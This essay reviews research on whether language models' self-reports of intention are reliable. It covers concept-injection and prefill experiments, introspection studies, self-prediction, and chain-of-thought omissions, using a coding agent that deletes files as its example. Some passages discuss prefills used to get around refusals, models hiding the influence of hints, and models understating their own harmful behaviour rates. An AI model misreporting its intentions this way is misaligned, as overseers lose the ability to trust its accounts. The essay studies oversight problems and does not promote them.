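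An actor playing Macbeth does not intend to kill anyone, but he has intentions of his own, which is why he would stop if the theatre caught fire. The comparison would support the role-play objection if a language model also had its own aims behind the role, or if its performance had no real effects. But an agent playing a tidy assistant can really delete files. If the role determines what the system does, and the system revises its plan for the reasons the character would have, it is hard to see what more an intention to delete them would require. That intention would last only as long as the role, though, and someone who could replace the character with a line of text could replace the intention too.

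### Why internal evidence needs behaviour

Goldstein and Levinstein expect the dispute to become easier for representationalists, because researchers have complete access to a model's internal states. Friedman and Duede doubt that such access is enough. They cite Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it for practical purposes. A barrister may accept in court that her client was at home on the night of the crime, and reason from there, without believing it. Belief and acceptance would both guide what she says, and a probe trained to detect "the client was at home" might respond to either. To tell them apart, one has to see how she behaves outside court, for instance when she decides whether to lend him her car.

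The labels that researchers choose can mislead them as well. A network trained on moves in the board game Othello develops a representation of the board. Researchers who looked for "black" and "white" squares got very different results from those who looked for "mine" and "yours". Similarly, a probe trained on examples labelled "intends to delete" may instead detect old files, or text about deletion.

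Friedman and Duede draw a parallel with neuroscience. Weakly electric fish sense their surroundings with an electric field, and when two of them meet, each shifts its signal to avoid jamming the other's. Scientists studied this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. They realised only when they watched the fish hunting that such broad signals mainly came from other fish, while prey produced narrow ones. They then tried narrow signals and found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

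Behaviour is also incomplete evidence of intention. An agent that fails to reach a goal may lack the ability rather than the goal, and Arghal and colleagues note that a system with the wrong goals could behave well when that served them. Friedman and Duede do not object to researchers looking inside models, but they argue that what researchers find there must account for behaviour in many different settings before anyone can call it a belief or an intention.

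For the agent with the test files, that would mean finding a state that is present before the agent deletes them, then changing the circumstances to see how the state responds. It should persist through an irrelevant interruption but disappear if someone else has already removed the files or the programmer says that she still needs them. Suppressing the state should make the agent keep the files, not just omit the sentence about deleting them.

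## Whether a model's report depends on what it intended

Suppose the agent deletes the source files along with the test files, and the programmer asks whether it meant to. "No, that was a mistake," it replies. A colleague who said this would be remembering what he had set out to do. The agent could give the same reply by rereading the conversation and noticing that nobody would want the source files gone. Even if researchers had found a state in its network that directed the deletion, the reply would be evidence about that state only if a different state would have led to a different reply.

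### Four conditions on a self-report

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic sets four conditions that a model's description of its own state must meet to count as introspective. The first is accuracy. Accuracy alone is not enough, because a model can correctly call itself "a transformer-based language model" without examining anything, just because its developers trained it to. The second condition is therefore that the description must causally depend on the state it describes, which Lindsey calls grounding.

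The third condition, internality, requires this dependence to run inside the network rather than through words the model has already written. A model tricked into ignoring its rules may notice this from its own strange replies, but so could anyone else reading the transcript.

Lindsey's fourth condition is that a network must represent the fact that it has a thought before or while it describes that thought. He calls this a metacognitive representation and explains it with an imaginary case. A researcher stimulates a network so that it is inclined to write "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The network begins "I am thinking about", as replies to that question tend to, and the inclination supplies the last word. The reply is accurate, depends on the network's state, and could not have been inferred from earlier text. But the network may have represented nothing about itself until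 it wrote the word. Similarly, an agent whose network is full of activity about deletion might complete "I intend to" with "delete the files" without representing any intention as its own.

Lindsey acknowledges that he does not demonstrate such representations directly. Instead, he asks questions that a model cannot answer correctly just by outputting whatever is active in its network.

### Adding a concept to a network

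To test for causal dependence, a researcher has to change the state and see whether the report changes. Concept injection does this by adding the activation pattern of a chosen concept to a model's activations. To obtain the pattern for "bread", Lindsey asked a model to tell him about bread, recorded its activations just before it replied, and subtracted the average of its activations for 100 other words. The injection is then a simple addition:

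h′ = h + αv

Here h is the list of activations for a token at one layer, v is the pattern for the concept, and α sets the strength.

In his first experiment, Lindsey told Claude models that he could inject "thoughts" into their networks and would do so in half the trials, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. The injections did not make it answer yes to unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

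Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported noticing something before or while it named the concept. In one reply, the model denied detecting anything, then used the word "amphitheaters", and only afterward reported an injected thought about amphitheaters. By then it could have been reading its own output. Successful replies also included claims he could not check, such as that the thought felt artificially placed, and he warns that the model may have invented them.

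### "Did you mean to say that?"

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the programmer's question. The model is given an ordinary sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and told to say immediately what word it thinks of. The researcher prefills its answer with a random word, such as "bread", and then asks whether it meant to say that or it was an accident. Models typically reply that it was an accident.

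The model's reply that the word was a mistake is correct, but it is weak evidence that the reply depended on what the model had intended. Bread has nothing to do with clocks, so someone who saw only the transcript would guess the same.

Lindsey then repeated the exchange with the same text but injected the concept of the prefilled word into the model's activations for the sentence, before the word appeared. Opus 4.1 claimed more often that it had meant to say the word, and it made up an explanation of how the word had come to mind. In one example, the model confidently gave a plausible explanation. In another, about bread, it seemed to recognise that its explanation was bizarre and backed away from it.

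This resembles choice blindness, in which people defended photographs they had not chosen. Those experiments used a card trick to swap the photograph, without changing the participants' earlier preference. Lindsey instead changed the model's earlier state and kept the word the same, to test whether the model's answer depended on that state.

Lindsey ran the experiment with 50 random pairs of sentences and words, and had another Claude model judge whether each reply claimed the word as intended. Any disturbance of the network might make the model apologise less, so he also injected the concept of a random word that did not match the prefilled one. He measured the reduction in apologies against this condition or the one with no injection, whichever had produced fewer apologies. He also checked how accurately the model could still copy out the sentence, in case the injection had overwritten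 the text.

The timing of the injection also mattered. When he injected the matching concept into the later question instead of the sentence, there was no similar reduction. For the model to claim the word, the concept of bread had to be active before the word appeared, not just when the model answered.

The reduction was largest in Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Many of the other models showed some reduction, but the smaller effects may be due to chance, because Lindsey reports each model's largest reduction over many combinations of layer and strength. If a model apologised 90% of the time whatever he did, a sample of 50 trials would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the largest reduction among many combinations could easily look like a small effect.

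At least for the larger effects, the models' answers depended on activations from before the prefilled word. The text was identical with and without the injection, so rereading it cannot explain the difference. This is good evidence of causal dependence and internality, and Lindsey obtained it by making the model give a wrong answer. The model claimed a word it had not produced as its own because he had altered the state it normally checks. Similarly, holding a match to a thermometer shows that it responds to heat, even though the reading will be wrong about the room.

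### What the earlier state could be

Lindsey uses the term prior "intention", usually with the quotation marks, for the state that the model consults, and explains it as a representation of the output the model predicts. On Bratman's account, an intention must settle what the agent will do. The injected state might settle that the answer will be "bread", or it might be only an expectation that "bread" will come next or an association between bread and the sentence.

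Lindsey recorded each pattern when the model was about to talk about the concept, which slightly favours the first possibility. His finding about layers counts against it. The injections that changed what the model claimed worked best a little over halfway through the network. In a related experiment, he injected a concept in the same way but let the model answer for itself. The best layer for getting it to name the concept while still reading the sentence correctly was about two-thirds of the way through. In the prefill experiment, injections at that layer did not make the model claim the prefilled word.

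Lindsey concludes that the model uses different mechanisms to report a thought and to check its output against earlier activity. The result also makes it less likely that the model checks the state that would have made it produce "bread", although a network could use a single state at several stages. A researcher could test this more directly by keeping the injection and removing the prefill. If the injections that make the model produce "bread" are the same ones that make it report having intended a prefilled "bread", the state it checks probably directs its answers.

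A model told to answer immediately with one word has no occasion to make further plans or resist reconsideration. The human equivalent is noticing a slip of the tongue. Someone who says "Tuesday" and at once adds "sorry, Thursday" has compared the word she said with what she was about to say, and she can do that without any views about her plans for the week. But an agent that says it meant to remove only the temporary files is reporting something that lasted much longer and covered many steps.

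A simple mechanism could explain the results. Lindsey suggests that some attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones, compare the word in the text with what the earlier activations made likely. This comparison is generally useful to a network because how surprising a text has been helps predict what comes next. It would be particularly useful to a chat model, since people often use prefills to get around refusals and developers train models to resist them. Such a mechanism could detect a mismatch without providing any other information about what the model had intended.

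### Recognising one's own words

In Lindsey's experiment, the prefilled word was obviously out of place. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, 2026) studied prefills that a model might plausibly have written. They collected 1,527 harmless questions with two possible answers, such as whether the model would choose indie or blockbuster games, and asked each one in seven wordings. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered consistently. They then planted text that argued for the opposite answer, either as unfinished working text, as the first 25 or so words of a reply, or as a complete reply from an earlier turn.

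The researchers let the model continue and then asked whether someone else had written any of its earlier text. When they had inserted text, Claude Opus 4.5 answered yes in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where they had inserted it. It never answered yes when the text was its own.

In this setting, Opus 4.5 claimed all the text it had written, but also between 65% and 91% of the planted text. Its denial that it wrote a passage is therefore strong evidence of a prefill, while its claim to have written one raises the odds that it did by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.5.

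These rates depend on how researchers ask. With the strongest prompting, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the planted working text. Warning models beforehand that prefills were possible increased detection, but it also made them deny writing more of their own text.

Wang and colleagues also recorded whether a model returned to its usual preference after the planted text. Across all the models, this was almost uncorrelated with whether the model disowned the text when asked (r = 0.08), though one might expect a model to return to its preference when it recognised that the text was foreign and to follow the text otherwise. In 32% to 40% of trials, Opus 4.5 either followed the text and then disowned it, or returned to its own preference but accepted the text as its own. The first was more common when the researchers had written the start of its reply (28% of trials), and the second when they had planted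 an earlier turn (also 28%).

Different cues seem to drive whether a model detects planted working text and whether it departs from it. When the researchers had another model rephrase the planted text, Anthropic's models detected it much more often but were hardly any more likely to depart from it. Whether the text argued against the model's usual preference strongly affected whether the model departed from it, but had a smaller, less consistent effect on detection. So an agent that abandons a planted plan may just be doing what it usually does, without recognising that the plan was not its own.

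Because style matters, a model can also correctly say whether it wrote a text without remembering any intention. A man who finds an unsigned note in his kitchen can tell from the handwriting that he wrote it, even if he has forgotten why. He learns something about himself this way, but a friend who knows his handwriting could learn the same thing.

Other cues were less reliable. The researchers showed models records of attempts at software problems, some their own and some by other models. Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim successful attempts as their own than failed ones. Claude Opus 4.6 denied making nearly all the attempts, including most of its own successful ones. In one set of records, the testing software had inserted hidden formatting tags into GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence of who had written the text, and removing them changed how often models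 claimed the text as their own.

If the programmer asks about authorship only after something has gone wrong, "I didn't write that" may partly be a response to the failure. She could also ask about successful sessions and compare the answers. The agent is unlikely to bring up authorship itself. When Wang and colleagues replaced a turn in a conversation and asked 14 models to continue, the models almost never mentioned the replacement, although several could detect it when asked.

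### Noticing that something is wrong without knowing what

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's first experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts. Qwen reported an injected thought in up to 54% of coherent replies, depending on the layer, and Llama in up to 32%. Neither model reported one when nothing was injected. But they named the right concept far less often, Qwen in at most about 14% of replies and Llama in at most about 13%.

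The models' wrong guesses had little to do with the concept the researchers injected. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21%. Other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete, pleasant things. If the models had partial knowledge of the concept, we would expect injecting "ocean" to produce some guesses of "river" or "ship". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an anomaly without access to its content, then guess what it is. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's view that people often make up the reasons for their behaviour.

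Correct guesses seem to depend partly on the concept continuing to influence the reply. When the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer, it detected injections nearly as often as before, but for injections at many layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. Correct guesses also came later in the replies than wrong ones. Qwen thus partly resembles Lindsey's imaginary model that is pushed into writing "love", except that Qwen has first detected something unusual.

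In Lindsey's experiment with prefilled words, by contrast, the content of the injection did matter, because the concept had to match the word. The two findings are compatible, since comparing is easier than naming. Someone who can't recall her old dentist's name may still recognise it when she hears it, and reject other names. Similarly, a model may be able to check whether a word matches an earlier state without being able to say what that state was.

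If the same holds for larger matters, an agent's statement "I didn't mean to delete those" deserves more trust than "I meant to delete the temporary files". The agent could make the first statement by detecting a mismatch, but the second requires knowing what it had intended instead. Without that knowledge, it can easily give a sensible answer, as Qwen did with "apple", and a sensible answer about files would be much harder to recognise as a guess.

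Some of the detections may not be real. Lederman and Mahowald also asked the models whether a researcher had injected a thought into *another* model, about which they could know nothing. At many layers, Qwen said yes as often as it did about itself. At one of the layers where it said yes more often about itself, injections still led it to agree 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often than that when asked about injections into itself, so the comparisons still show some sensitivity to its own state. But a yes from Qwen overstates what it has detected. Such controls are also hard to interpret, and the researchers now consider their earlier analysis of the question about another model incomplete.

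### How the question changes the answer

A model may contain information about its state without reporting it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, during the first exchange of a conversation. They removed the injection before asking the model whether it detected anything in its previous message. The model's probability of answering yes was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one.

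They then added a document that explained how a network can draw on its earlier activations and quoted the summary of Lindsey's paper. With the document, the probability of a yes rose to 39.9% after an injection, but only to 0.8% without one. The likelihood ratio of a yes therefore rose from 1.5 to about 50. If the document had merely prompted the model to answer yes, it would have done so about equally often with and without an injection.

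A researcher who used only the plain question would have concluded that the model couldn't detect injections. The same document had the opposite effect on Llama-3.3-70B, whose accuracy fell from 75% to 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The Qwen model was most accurate, at 84%, when it was given meaningless filler text and then asked vaguely whether some concept seemed especially prominent. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge that a model could answer this vaguer question simply because the concept was still active, without detecting any tampering. They don't fully understand why the wording matters so much.

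Pearson-Vogel and colleagues read the model's leaning at each layer and found that the probability of a yes after an injection could come close to 100% late in the network, then fall sharply in the last two or three layers. Training may cause this drop if it teaches assistants to deny having inner states. They cite work by Macar and colleagues on another model, Gemma3-27B, in which suppressing the activity associated with refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. An agent that denies having intended something may therefore have learned to give such denials regardless of what its network contains.

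Psychologists have long worried that asking people about a state of mind may alter it. Part of this worry does not apply to a language model, because later tokens can draw on the network's activations for earlier tokens but cannot change them. The programmer's question "Did you mean to delete the source files?" therefore cannot change what the network computed before the deletion.

Her question can still affect which of those earlier activations influence the reply, and it can encourage a particular answer. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave the Qwen model a poetic text about salience and attention, it had a 47% probability of reporting an injection when there had been none, and injecting a concept made such a report less likely. The programmer can guard against this by saving the session before her question and asking it in several different ways, each time from the saved copy.

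Asking about an intention is more likely to change it when it concerns a future action than a past one. If a user asks an agent whether it intends to delete the files after the build, the question becomes part of the text the agent works from, and may lead it to make a plan it didn't have. The user could let another copy of the session continue without the question and compare what the two copies do.

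### Parts of the network that control the report

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that turn an internal change into a report. They showed three smaller models a text with ten labelled tokens and either injected a concept at one of the tokens or did nothing. The model had to give the label of the affected token or answer "none". Only the first token of its answer counted, so it could not use its own words as a clue. On average, the models chose the right token in 44% to 66% of trials with an injection, compared with 10% for random guessing.

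The researchers found two groups of attention heads. The "gate heads", in the middle layers, affect whether the model reports a change at all. When the researchers replaced these heads' output with output from a run without an injection, the model tended to answer "none", even if other heads still carried information about where the injection was. One or two "router heads" in a later layer help select the token that the model names. By redirecting these heads' attention to a different token, the researchers could often make the model name that token instead, although there had been no injection there.

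This makes the causal dependence of the reports much more concrete, because the researchers could interrupt or misdirect it at particular points. It also shows that reports can fail in separate ways, since the gate may suppress a report of a real change, or the model may correctly report a change but give the wrong location. The task is narrow, though, and performance varied with details that should not matter. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, the Llama model correctly answered "none" in only 13% of trials without an injection, compared with 97% when the labels were letters in alphabetical order.

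### Whether this is introspection

Singh and colleagues argue that none of this establishes introspection. According to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' summary of the argument, introspection requires access that others lack and a second process that examines the model's own first process. Singh and colleagues found that models that detect injections could not reliably distinguish them from comparable changes to the text they were reading. A system aware of its own states should be able to tell whether something is odd about its thinking or about the text, while a general anomaly detector might respond to both in the same way.

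Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly counts as introspective access if the change is internal, the report depends on the change through an internal route, and the report does not simply put the change into words. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues are more cautious and do not claim that their model monitors its own states. Their model did about equally well when the question wrongly described the injection as a permanent change to its weights, which suggests that it couldn't tell what kind of change had occurred.

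Part of this disagreement is about what "introspection" means, and Lindsey compares several definitions. Comsa and Shanahan count a report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process connects the two. This would include a report from a model that works out its state by rereading its replies. Song and colleagues object that introspection should give a system an advantage over outsiders. They require a process that is more reliable than any an outsider without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less.

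On Song's definition, the same answer can be introspective in one case and not in another. When a model says it didn't intend "bread" after a sentence about a clock, a program that uses little compute could do as well by comparing the meanings of the words. When the planted text is a sentence in the model's own style that argues for an answer it would normally reject, someone who doesn't know the model could not easily match a correct answer. This advantage matters to the programmer too, because she has little reason to ask an agent about its intention if she could work out an equally good answer from the log.

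A more philosophical objection is that people do not normally learn their intentions by inspecting a state. On Moran's account, someone who is asked what she intends to do considers what to do, and her answer is her decision. A mechanism that checks old activations, however reliable, would then be the wrong model of first-person authority. This objection has some force against treating these experiments as evidence about statements like "I will delete the test files". It has much less force when the question is "Did you mean to do that?", because deciding what to do now does not settle what one intended earlier. To answer that question, a person or a model needs some trace of the earlier state.

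Singh's objection also matters less for that question than for larger claims about self-awareness. To find out whether the agent deleted the source files by mistake, the programmer needs its answer to depend on what directed the deletion. Such an answer would be useful to her even if the agent had no concept of itself as having intentions. But she also needs to know that the answer depends on what directed the deletion, and an experiment in which a researcher adds a foreign pattern cannot show that it does in ordinary use.

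### Whether the report and the choice share a source

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, compared what goes on in a network when it makes a choice with what goes on when it describes how it chooses. They trained Qwen3 models to choose on behalf of invented characters, each with hidden preferences. One character, Gregor Samsa, chose between washing machines according to fixed weights for noise, price and other features. The training showed the models only which machine he chose and never stated the weights. (Whether models can describe tendencies that they have learned in this way is a larger question.)

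After some training, the largest model's choices fitted the hidden weights well, with a correlation of 0.82. But when the researchers asked it for the weights in a separate session, its answers correlated at only 0.25 with the weights its choices implied. After further training on choices alone, the first correlation rose to 0.92 and the second to 0.83. Both versions of the model chose well, but only the later one described its choices accurately.

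They used these two versions to build 32 pairs of models, each pair trained on the same new character. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to the choices and to the descriptions. They then measured how similar the two sets of contributions were, on a scale where 1 means proportional and 0 means unrelated. The average was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. The descriptions relied most on the same layer in both kinds of model. The choices also relied most on that layer in the accurate models, but on a much later one in the inaccurate models. The inaccurate models seem to have learned the preferences in parts of the weights that contributed little to their descriptions.

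This method provides evidence that injection does not, because the researchers did not have to plant a thought. They could also compute the measure without reading the descriptions or knowing whether they were true. But the average of 0.34 is far from 1, so even the accurate models used partly different computations for the two tasks. The researchers had also trained lasting preferences into the models, whereas the intention to delete some files may exist for only part of one session. To apply the method to the agent, a researcher would have to compare what produces "I meant to delete only the test files" with what produced the deletion command. If the two had little in common, the sentence would be poor evidence of what the agent had intended, even if it happened to be true.

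## Whether stated intentions match conduct, and how training shapes them

The programmer can compare what the agent says about its conduct with what it does, although she cannot compare the parts of the network that produced a sentence with the parts that produced a deletion. Researchers have made many comparisons between statements and conduct, and their results seem to conflict. Models describe some of their tendencies quite accurately, but describe others no better than a stranger could.

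### Tendencies learned from examples

Much of the favourable evidence comes from experiments that deliberately give a model a tendency. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) describes how Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of risk-seeking or risk-averse choices that never named the tendency. When the researchers later asked the models about themselves, without showing them any examples, the models could say which tendency they had.

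The models had no transcript to reread, so they may have had some access to their own tendency to take risks. But training a model to make risky choices may, as a side effect, train it to call itself a risk-taker, since people who write about taking risks often describe themselves as bold.

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a very small change to a model is enough to produce such descriptions. A single "rank-1 adapter" did it, which changes a table of weights W as follows:

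W′ = W + baᵀ

Here a and b are lists of numbers. The adapter measures how strongly the pattern a is present in the activations and adds the pattern b in proportion. Adding one fixed pattern to the activations, as in concept injection, reproduced the full effect. If one small change alters both the conduct and the description, the two have a common cause, as causal dependence requires. But a constant push towards risk might make a model write about risk whatever the question, like Lindsey's imaginary network pushed into writing "love". A tester could check for this by asking the model to describe other people. If it calls everyone a risk-taker, its description of itself is weak evidence.

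A general push of that kind could not explain what Plunkett and colleagues found. They used much the same design as the later study of Gregor Samsa and his washing machines, but with GPT-4o, a smaller version of it, and 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. The researchers drew the weights for five features of the options at random between −100 and +100. A character chose whichever option o had the higher total:

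w₁o₁ + w₂o₂ + w₃o₃ + w₄o₄ + w₅o₅

The models saw 50 choices by each character. The weights were random, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, and the models could not infer his preferences from common sense.

After training, the models' stated weights correlated with the weights implied by their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. For the original models, which had not learned the preferences, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01. Further training on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also improved the models' reports about 100 new characters whose preferences had not been trained into the models, raising the correlation for GPT-4o from 0.46 to 0.71. The highest correlation found for people describing their own choices is about 0.80.

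These figures are impressive, given that no text had described the preferences to the models. Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected, since learning the preferences may also have taught the models to report them. The reports also concern how much a factor matters in a choice, and an agent can give great weight to a tidy release without having decided to delete any files.

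### Predicting one's own answers

A statement of intention is closer to a prediction about a particular act. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict a property of a reply they had not yet given. For example, if a model would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", and is asked for the second character of that reply, the right answer is "u". The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning first.

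The models predicted their own replies poorly at first, so the researchers trained each one on thousands of facts about its replies and tested it on new kinds of prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. To test whether a model had learned anything about itself that an outsider could not, they trained other models on the same facts. Llama 70B predicted its own replies correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's replies correctly 31.8% of the time. Llama predicted GPT-4o's replies correctly 36.6% of the time, compared with GPT-4o's own 49.4%. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour did not bring its accuracy up to Llama's.

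The researchers then took the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and changed that behaviour by training it on replies from a Claude model. Although they gave it no new training in prediction, its predictions matched its new replies more often than its old ones (35.4% against 21.7%), so it was not simply relying on memorised facts about itself.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, meaning that a model works out internally what it would write and then identifies the property it was asked about. This resembles Moran's account of how people answer questions about their intentions. It would also explain why the models could not predict the tone of a film review they would write, or the length of a reply, any better than by always guessing the most common answer. A network cannot write a whole review internally before producing one word. Predicting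 a deletion thousands of tokens ahead seems more like predicting the review's tone than like predicting the second letter of "Fuji", although an agent with room for working text could plan the deletion first.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, think Binder and colleagues may have measured similarity between models rather than introspection. A model resembles itself more than any other model does, so it should predict itself best even without special access to itself. GPT-4o is too different from Llama for a fair comparison. A fairer one would use a near-twin, such as the same model trained again from a different random start.

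Song and colleagues ran a test with such twins, among 21 open models. Each item gave a model two sentences that differed slightly, only one of them grammatical. The model's direct preference was the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities it gave them:

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

The researchers also asked the model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it leaned towards each answer. If models have privileged access, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than they match a twin's, but they did not. The match was always weak, with correlations never above 0.25. It depended on how similar the two models were, and when a model was compared with itself, the match was no stronger than that similarity would predict. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, gave the same result.

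This is a serious objection to the word "introspection", but it does not refute *Looking Inward*. Song and colleagues tested models without training them to predict themselves, and Binder's models were poor at the task before such training. Giving Binder's training to two nearly identical models would settle the matter, but nobody has done so. Song and colleagues acknowledge that other settings might yield a positive result. They also explain Betley's results without self-access. On their account, a model that learns to write insecure code may call its code insecure because its original training text described similar code that way.

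Lindsey takes a position between the two in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey argues that models predict themselves better than they predict others because each has access to its own learned abstractions, but that this doesn't demonstrate explicit awareness of their own processing. Even without such awareness, an accurate prediction by the programmer's agent of its next action would be useful to her, and it would still be useful if a near-twin of the agent could predict that action equally well.

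### What models say they would do

The main weakness of models' statements about their conduct in general is that they can be inaccurate. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict whether they would change an answer when a user asked, "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5% of the time.

*Strangers to Themselves* extends this comparison to nine tests of behaviour and 12 model entries, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. The tests covered behaviours such as giving way to pushback, lying under pressure, misusing tools and breaking a company's policy. Each test has many conditions. In the pushback test, each condition is an exam subject, and the researchers recorded how often the model abandoned a correct answer in that subject. They then asked the model to predict these rates. A model with accurate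 self-knowledge should at least be able to predict in which subjects it gives way most.

When the models were given a plain description of the situation, they showed almost no such knowledge. The average correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.04. In the pushback test, Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would give way 0% of the time in every subject. The average rate at which other models gave way had a correlation of 0.37 with Llama's actual rates.

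Models predicted their own behaviour better, at 0.24, when they saw the exact questions from the test. But when they were asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", their answers predicted each model's behaviour at least as well (0.28). So did other models' answers about themselves (0.35). A model's answers about itself matched its own behaviour at 0.27 and other models' behaviour at 0.25. That gap should have been much larger if the answers had drawn on anything specific to the model. The frontier models described themselves no better than the small ones, and letting them reason first didn't help.

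In the tests of whether an agent keeps to a company's policy, most of the measurable variation was specific to each model, yet the plain self-reports correlated with behaviour at only 0.01 and 0.08. Similarity between models therefore seems unlikely to explain these low correlations. In some other tests, AI assistants do behave much alike (they mostly find the same exam subjects hard, for example), so there may be little for a self-report to reveal.

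Mentioning the model in the question did have one consistent effect. Where a high rate was harmful, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Where a high rate was to their credit, they predicted higher rates for themselves. The programmer may therefore learn more by asking "How often do coding agents delete files without permission?" than by asking her own agent whether it would. *Strangers to Themselves* concludes that an assurance of the form "I would not" is no reason to relax. (Some other studies have found that models' stated preferences do predict their behaviour in particular settings, but those studies had no comparison with what a generic description would have predicted.)

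These findings do not contradict Binder's. *Strangers to Themselves* suggests a possible explanation but does not test it. What a model would write next depends on a computation that it can carry out while answering, but how often it gives way across hundreds of conversations is a fact about the weights as a whole and does not appear in any single computation. If this is right, "I will delete the test files once the build passes" is more likely to reflect self-knowledge than "I never delete anything without asking". The agent could have a plan for this session that supports the first statement, but it would need something like a record of its past conduct to support the second.

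Even when given records of their own behavior, models predicted it no better than another model did. Each model saw its own measured rates in some conditions and predicted the rest. The correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for Claude Sonnet 4, a different model given the same records.

### Reasons that the working text leaves out

An agent's chain of thought often omits something that influenced its decision, even though the agent writes it while deciding, which might seem to make it better evidence of intention than an answer to a question. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere tested this by planting hints. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) summarises the method. A model answers multiple-choice questions, sometimes with a hint about the right answer, such as an earlier answer or a note hidden in the question's metadata.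 If the model frequently switches to the hinted answer, the hint must have influenced it. The chain of thought mentioned this influence in only 20% to 30% of cases.

A model's failure to mention a hint is therefore only weak evidence that it ignored the hint. Suppose a model mentions a hint in 25% of the cases where it relied on one, and never otherwise. If the probability that it relied on the hint was 0.5 beforehand, working text that doesn't mention the hint lowers that probability only to about 0.43, while a mention raises it to 1. The programmer therefore has good reason to investigate a line in the working text such as "remove the logs so the error doesn't show", but little reason to be reassured if she finds no such line.

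A model may leave out a hint because its training text seldom explains an exam answer by saying that somebody gave the answer away. Some researchers have instead taken the omissions as a sign that models try to deceive, but the shoppers who chose the right-hand stockings also failed to mention what had influenced them, and nobody accused them of deceit. The hint tests also concern the causes of an answer, and a model could report those unreliably and still follow the plans it writes down.

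The results date from 2025, and newer models may mention hints more or less often. Two findings from 2026 suggest that writing out reasoning does not give a model self-knowledge. In *Strangers to Themselves*, reasoning made some models better at predicting behaviour from the test questions, but it improved their predictions about AI agents in general just as much. Reasoning could also change whether a model answered at all. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to answer a question about its own record on harmful behaviour when reasoning was off, but answered it when reasoning was on.

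### How training can fix the words

A language model first learns to talk about intentions from people, who usually have the intentions they express. Later training rewards some of the model's descriptions of itself over others. Neither stage checks whether those descriptions are true, and, as *Strangers to Themselves* points out, neither rewards the model for keeping track of its own tendencies.

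A developer would want an agent to write "I'll check with you before deleting anything". Suppose that, before any training on this sentence, an agent that intends to check writes it 60% of the time and an agent without that intention writes it 20% of the time, giving a likelihood ratio of 3. If raters then reward the sentence wherever it appears, both rates may rise to 98%, and the ratio falls to 1. The sentence is then no longer evidence of whether the agent intends to check. The intention may also have become more common, if the same training rewarded agents for checking, but the developer could not learn that from the sentence.

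Training can produce denials in the same way. In *AI and Consciousness*, Comșa (2026) reports that when Google's Gemini 3 Flash was asked in March 2026 whether it was conscious, it said no and added that it had no "self" behind the screen. Comșa, who works at Google DeepMind, thinks it highly likely that this answer came from training the model to respond safely and neutrally, rather than from the model's own assessment. She also notes that it is odd to use "I" to deny having a self. An agent might likewise write "As an AI, I have no intentions" while holding to a plan, adjusting it to obstacles and dropping it for good reasons. Its denial would be no better as evidence than a claim to have intentions.

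*The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella, 2025) describes a "credibility trap". If developers train a system to deny inner states, to claim them, or even to say that it doesn't know whether it has them, the resulting statements are suspect. Petruzella concludes that no training regime avoids this problem.

Training undermines a statement as evidence when it rewards the statement regardless of whether it is true, so some kinds of statement are affected more than others. Developers can reward a weather model for saying "70% chance of rain" only when it rains on about 70% of such days, and nobody thinks this makes its forecasts suspect. They could do something similar with statements that later conduct can confirm, such as "I will delete the test files," but not with "I am conscious," which conduct cannot confirm.

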